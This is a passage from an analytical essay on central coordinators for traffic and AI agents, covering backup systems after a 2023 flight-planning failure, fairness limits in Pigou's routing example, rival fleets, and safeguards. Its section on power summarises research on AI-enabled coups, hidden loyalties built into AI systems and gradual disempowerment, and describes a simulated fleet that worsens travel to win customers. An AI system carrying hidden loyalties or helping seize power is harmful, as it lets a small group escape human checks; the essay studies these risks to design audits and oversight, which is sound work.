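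The second program does not have to be as good as the first. Suppose a simple backup on Pigou's roads saves only half as much time as the planner does. If it runs 0.1% of the time, it adds less than half a second to the average trip over the year. A simple backup that works differently can therefore be a better choice than a copy of a sophisticated coordinator.

People can also serve as a backup, but they are expensive. NATS estimated that about 200 extra staff could enter plans by hand at 80% of the automatic system's capacity, for £10.75 million a year. Even if the staff prevented all the losses, they would pay for themselves only if a failure as costly as the one in August 2023 happened every seven to nine years. NATS also expected more typing errors, and the inquiry agreed that the expense was not justified.

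The inquiry preferred the simpler safeguard of setting aside data that would stop the system. NATS objected that the software could not determine whether one plan was faulty or many, so it was safer to stop and alert an engineer. That is a good reason to stop the main system, but it doesn't justify giving the backup the same plan. The manufacturer agreed, with hindsight, that the design should have prevented this.

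## Who controls the coordinator and who bears its costs

Even a coordinator that never fails has to decide who takes the slow route. In Pigou's two-road example, the best plan gives half the drivers a trip twice as long as the others', though no driver is worse off than they would be without a coordinator. The best plan for some other road networks does make some drivers much worse off.

### Unequal trips under the best plan

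Suppose Pigou's long road takes 108 minutes instead of 60. Selfish drivers all take the short road and need 60 minutes each. A planner minimizing the average trip would send a tenth of them down the long road, which cuts the trip on the short road to 54 minutes. Nine drivers in ten save 6 minutes, while the tenth loses 48, nearly doubling their trip. The average trip falls by only 36 seconds, to 59.4 minutes.

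This inequality has a limit. Su, Alanqary and colleagues (2026) explain in *Average Unfairness in Routing Games* that under the best plan with linear delays, no trip takes more than twice as long as another between the same two places. Under that plan, the delays and marginal-cost tolls along each route in use add up to the same total. With linear delays the toll is never larger than the delay, so this total is at most twice the quickest trip's time, and no trip takes longer than the total. With delays of degree n the limit is n + 1 times, so the best plan for degree-4 delays could give some of Pigou's drivers 12-minute trips and others 60-minute trips.

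A planner can also set a stricter limit and minimize total travel time within it. On Pigou's original roads, this gives the following plans.

| Slowest trip, at most | Drivers on the short road | Trip on the short road | Average trip | Share of the possible saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times the quickest | 50% | 30 minutes | 45.0 minutes | 100% |
| 1.5 times | 67% | 40 minutes | 46.7 minutes | 89% |
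| 1.25 times | 80% | 48 minutes | 50.4 minutes | 64% |
| 1.1 times | 91% | 54.5 minutes | 55.0 minutes | 33% |

If the long road takes 108 minutes, a moderate limit of 1.5 keeps everyone off it, and the average driver loses only 36 seconds.

Su and colleagues prefer to limit the average trip relative to the quickest one, because a limit on the slowest trip can rule out a good plan over a single very long trip. They proved that limiting the average never leads to a higher total travel time than limiting the slowest trip to the same multiple of the quickest, and it led to a lower one in nearly all their tests on four road networks. But a low average can still include some very long trips. With the 108-minute road, the average trip under the best plan is only 1.1 times the quickest, although a tenth of the drivers take twice as long as the rest. A planner who wants to protect those drivers has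 to limit the slowest trip.

Finding the best plan under a limit on the slowest trip is generally intractable, according to *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in Traffic Routing via Interpolated Traffic Assignment* (2021). In their tests, Su and colleagues therefore used an approximation that combines two aims, minimizing total travel time and matching the drivers' own equilibrium, and varied the weight on each.

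Drivers can also take turns on the slow road. If that road takes 108 minutes, each driver would use it once every ten days and average 59.4 minutes per trip. This evens out the burden only for people who travel often, and many of them would surely refuse to do it to save an average of 36 seconds a day.

How efficient a system appears depends on how the planner measures and compares people's costs. *Invariant Price of Anarchy* (Shilov, He and colleagues, 2025) points out that a fixed delay outside the planner's control changes the price of anarchy without changing anyone's behaviour. If all of Pigou's drivers first spend an hour reaching the two roads, the ratio falls from 1.33 to 1.14, although the planner still saves an average of 15 minutes per driver. A planner who adds up travel times would split the drivers evenly between the roads, but one who cares only about the slowest trip has no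 reason to intervene, since that trip takes 60 minutes either way. In a case study of Zurich, Shilov and colleagues found that the same tolls can look much more or less efficient depending on how the planner combines people's costs. Choosing to minimise total travel time is therefore a value judgement that whoever runs the coordinator makes for everyone.

A coordinator can include fairness in its goal. Bai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Routing Guidance for Emerging Transportation Systems with Improved Dynamic Trip Equity*, simulated 1,000 vehicles in Boston and scored each trip on its time, cost and convenience. Their guidance made these scores about 11.4% more equal than sending every vehicle by the shortest route. A measure of equality needs to be paired with a measure of trip quality, because a coordinator can also make trips more equal by making the good ones worse.

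### Inequality without a planner

Leaving decisions with the agents does not make the results equal either. In *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents*, Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos (2026) simulated 200 commuters who learned routes by trial and error in a version of Braess's network. Half started from one place and half from another. When both groups learned equally fast, neither had a lasting advantage. When one group learned up to five times as fast, its trips became shorter than the other group's after the extra link opened, and stayed shorter. The total time lost was about the same in both cases, so a measure of efficiency would not have shown the difference.

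The researchers then modelled the Amsterdam metro. At equilibrium, a line opened in 2018 and a further, hypothetical line would together cut the gap between commuters from the west and the east by more than 80%. But when the two groups learned at different speeds, the slower group sometimes kept a disadvantage that the equilibrium analysis does not predict. Faster learning represents better information and more freedom to experiment, which the researchers link to wealth. The simulation shows that differences in learning speed can matter, but it does not measure how large they are among real commuters.

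AI agents could widen this kind of gap if richer customers can buy better ones. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) raise this concern in *Virtual Agent Economies*, a Google DeepMind proposal for markets in which AI agents trade with one another. One of their remedies is to give each user's agent the same starting budget in an auction, but an equal budget does not make the agents equally good at bidding.

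Inequality is at least easier to correct under a planner, who can change the assignments, than among learning agents, where nobody chose the result or has the job of changing it.

### Several coordinators instead of one

If one coordinator has too much power, an obvious remedy is to have several. On Pigou's roads, rival fleets lose part of the possible saving for the same reason as regional coordinators do, because each ignores the delay it causes the others. A short calculation gives the loss for any number k of equal fleets. Let F be the share of all traffic on the short road and y the part of it that belongs to one fleet. If that fleet moves another vehicle to the short road, the vehicle needs F hours and delays the fleet's other vehicles by y hours in total. The fleet therefore stops when F + y = 1, the time on the long road. Since F = ky, each fleet sends 1/(k+1) of the total traffic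 down the short road, and F = k/(k+1). The average trip, in hours, is

1 − F + F² = (k² + k + 1) / (k + 1)².

Two rival coordinators therefore achieve 8/9 of the possible saving, three achieve 3/4, and ten achieve a third. Splitting a monopoly in two adds less than two minutes to the average driver's trip and produces exactly the same traffic as one planner with a fairness limit of 1.5.

Fleets of different sizes share the burden unevenly. Geffner, Karpas and Tennenholtz (2025), in *When Competition Helps*, solved the problem for fleets of any size. By their formula, if one fleet has 90% of the traffic and the other 10%, the large fleet splits its vehicles evenly between the two roads and the small one sends all its vehicles down the short road. The small fleet's customers then travel for 33 minutes, while the large fleet's average 46.5. This gives customers a reason to leave the large fleet,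 which works against monopoly. But the time saved by the plan disappears as the traffic breaks up into many small fleets.

Geffner and colleagues also asked whether rival fleets could reach the optimum if they shared the roads every day and passengers could override their assigned routes. In their scheme, every fleet splits its traffic evenly between the roads and rotates its passengers between them. If anyone breaks the plan, all the fleets route selfishly for some days. With four equal fleets, the short road then takes 48 minutes, longer than the plan's 45-minute average, so no one gains by breaking the plan. With two fleets, the short road takes only 40 minutes during the punishment, so a passenger who always takes it does better than one who obeys. Geffner and colleagues proved that the scheme works whenever each fleet has less than a quarter of the traffic, but that no scheme of this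 kind works with one or two fleets.

This argument for competition is surprising but narrow. It assumes that everyone cares enough about the future, and it rules out punishments that hurt every fleet at once. A single planner does not need the threat of punishment if its passengers cannot override the route. Rival firms can also keep prices high by watching and punishing one another in a similar way, so a regulator that allowed the scheme for routes would have to keep it from spreading to fares.

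### When fleets do worse than individual drivers

On other networks, coordinating a fleet can make traffic worse. *The Impact of Oligopolistic Competition in Networks* (Cominetti, Correa and Stier-Moses, 2009) gives an example with one unit of independent drivers and a fleet of the same size. Both groups can use a shared road that takes x hours when it carries x units. Each group also has its own road, which takes 1.9 hours for the independent drivers and 2.8 hours for the fleet. In the best plan, the fleet takes the shared road and the independent drivers take their own, for a total travel time of 1 + 1.9 = 2.9.

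At equilibrium, the fleet sends a tenth of its vehicles down its slow road to relieve the rest, and all the independent drivers use the shared road. Total travel time is 1.9 × 1.9 + 0.1 × 2.8 = 3.89, which is 1.34 times the optimum. If the fleet's vehicles had chosen individually, they would all have used the shared road, a tenth of the independent drivers would have used their own road, and the total would have been 3.80. Because independent drivers take the space the fleet frees on the shared road, the fleet's average trip rises from 1.90 to 1.99 hours, while theirs stays at 1.9.

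Cominetti and colleagues proved that with linear delays, the loss from k rival fleets is at most a factor of (3k + 1)/(2k + 2), which never exceeds 3/2. This limit is 1.17 for two fleets and 1.41 for ten, and it passes 4/3, the limit for individual drivers, once there are more than five. The bound rises quickly for steeper delays. For degree 3 it is about 7.8, compared with 1.9 for individual drivers, although the worst example in the paper has a ratio of only 1.98. Roughgarden and Schoppmann (2015), in *Local smoothness and the price of anarchy in splittable congestion games*, later proved a bound that is the best possible for almost any kind of delay, and it also gets worse as delays become less linear.

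Concentrating control is safer in simpler settings. Cominetti and colleagues showed that fleets of equal size with the same start and destination never do worse than individual drivers, and that fewer fleets do at least as well as more. Under certain conditions, a single fleet that grows among individual drivers never makes traffic less efficient, according to *On the impact of coordinated fleets size on traffic efficiency* (2024). For efficiency alone, one large coordinator is often better than several, so the case for rival coordinators is mainly that they limit each other's power.

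Rivals may also compete for customers in harmful ways. Jamróz, Gorczyca and Kucharski (2026), in *Randomized routing strategies of fleets of CAVs may prove market efficient*, simulated 200 drivers who chose each day between driving themselves and joining a fleet of automated vehicles. The two roads were identical, and the fleets earned money in proportion to market share. One successful strategy was to crowd most of the fleet onto a randomly chosen road each day, so that independent drivers could not predict the quicker road. The fleet gave the quicker road to the customers who were hardest to keep. It also promised everyone half the best achievable average time.

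This strategy won more customers than honestly trying to minimise travel time, and it made the average trip longer. A rival that kept to efficient routing lost customers. When about half of a fleet's pay depended on everyone's average travel time instead, efficient routing became competitive again. The simulated fleets knew exactly how each driver felt about them, which real companies would have to guess. Even so, the simulation clearly shows how a coordinator can gain by making travel worse for people outside its control.

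### The argument from power

A coordinator of many AI agents could affect much more than travel times. The argument that this gives its owner too much power has four premises:

1. The coordinator sees what all the agents are doing.
2. The agents and the people they serve come to depend on it.
3. Its owner can use it to favour itself.
4. Whoever controls enough AI agents no longer needs the cooperation of other people.

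The first premise holds for a coordinator that assigns every action, but it is weaker for one that only sets tolls.

Dependence on the coordinator varies more. Drivers who still know the roads lose little by ignoring a routing service, and customers of the large fleet on Pigou's roads would gain by leaving it. Agents without their own information or computing power cannot leave so easily, and technical outages have already shown how helpless they can be. If an owner removes these abilities to save money, the agents lose their protection against the owner.

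Favouritism is easy to carry out and hard to detect. Suppose the planner on Pigou's roads puts its own customers on the short road every day. The average trip is still 45 minutes, the same as under a fair rotation, so a regulator who looks only at the average will find nothing wrong.

The argument depends most on its fourth premise, which *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) develops. In the past, people who seized power needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and others, any of whom could refuse. AI systems that can do the same work could let a small group seize power without them. The paper describes three dangers: AI systems that are openly loyal to one leader, hidden loyalties built into widely used systems, and exclusive access to the most powerful systems. A central coordinator could combine all three, since one change to it can redirect every agent at once.

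But whether the premise holds depends on what the agents do. A company that directs a million warehouse robots still needs customers, courts and electricity suppliers. The same control over agents that run an army, a police force or a government's offices would be far more dangerous. The argument is therefore a strong objection to one coordinator for many important institutions, but a much weaker objection to one for a fleet of delivery vehicles.

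Dispersing control among many rival agents could also leave most people powerless. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that economies and states serve people partly because they need people's work, taxes and consent. If AI takes over that work, this need weakens, and people could gradually lose influence without anyone planning it. Competition can speed this up, because firms and states that keep people in charge may fall behind those that do not.

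### The reply that a centre is easier to regulate

Defenders of central coordination can answer that power is easier to control when everyone can see who holds it. When British flight planning failed in 2023, the regulator knew which company to question, and an inquiry could trace the failure to one flight plan. If fifty independent agents from fifty firms jam the same road, a regulator has no single company to question, because each agent made an ordinary choice and none caused the jam alone.

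*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, argues that very general abilities might first appear in a network of specialised agents that trade skills, with no single developer responsible for the whole. It proposes confining such agents to designed markets with transaction records, reputations and human oversight. The agents would still make their own decisions, but a regulator could inspect the records. Someone would have to run the market and decide who may enter, which creates a new central authority.

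The reply is convincing for accidents and ordinary unfairness, because a court can order a visible company to pay compensation or change its rules, and the company has assets to lose. The reply is much weaker against deliberate abuse of power. A regulator can know who owns a coordinator and still miss a hidden loyalty in it. The regulator may also be unable to switch off a system that a whole city depends on. And if the government controls the coordinator, it would have to restrain itself.

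Control over a large number of independent agents may be less dispersed than it looks. If most of the agents run on models from a few companies, a regulator can start with those companies. But each company could also change the behaviour of millions of agents with one update, which weakens the claim that independent agents spread power.

### Safeguards

The owner of a coordinator should publish the coordinator's objective in enough detail for others to check it. "Minimise total travel time", for example, doesn't determine who takes the long road. The published rule should also say how the coordinator weighs different people, how unequal their trips are allowed to be, and what the owner is paid for. Jamróz and colleagues' results suggest that what the owner is paid for can change a coordinator's behaviour more than its stated purpose does.

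Auditors then need records of individual assignments, grouped by customer. Suppose a planner on Pigou's roads claims to pick each driver's road by coin toss. If one driver gets the long road on 15 or more of 20 days, that is weak evidence of bias, since it happens to about 2% of drivers by chance. But if the owner's 1,000 best customers get the long road on 48% of their trips instead of 50%, that makes 9,600 long trips over 20 days instead of 10,000, while chance alone would typically shift the number by only about 70. Even slight favouritism towards a large group is therefore easy to detect, if the auditor knows who belongs to the group and can trust the records. This kind of audit would miss a hidden loyalty that takes effect only once, in a crisis.

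The right to leave protects people only if leaving is practical, which means they need their own data and another service or a working fallback. But the right can also undermine a good plan. A driver who leaves a fair rotation on Pigou's roads and always takes the short road cuts their average trip from 45 minutes to 30, so people leave fair coordinators as well as unfair ones. A modest toll on the short road for drivers outside the plan can correct this. If the toll is worth 15 minutes to them, their 30-minute trip is equivalent to a 45-minute one, and only drivers who get less than their fair share of short trips have a reason to leave. A much higher toll would trap these drivers, whom the right to leave should protect.

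Rules against self-preference can prohibit a coordinator from favouring its owner's agents, or ban the owner from having agents in the same market at all. The outright ban is easier to enforce, because a regulator does not have to judge each assignment. It may reduce efficiency somewhat, for example where a platform's own AI model would have added useful competition to an auction.

To prevent the gravest abuses, Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers train AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, that independent experts check the systems for hidden loyalties, and that no person or small group have sole access to the most capable ones. The last recommendation can be applied to a coordinator by requiring several independent bodies to approve any change to its objective. Joint approval also slows down legitimate changes, so it suits the coordinator's rules better than its daily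 decisions. In an emergency, any one of these bodies should be able to halt the agents, but restarting them should require approval from all of the bodies.
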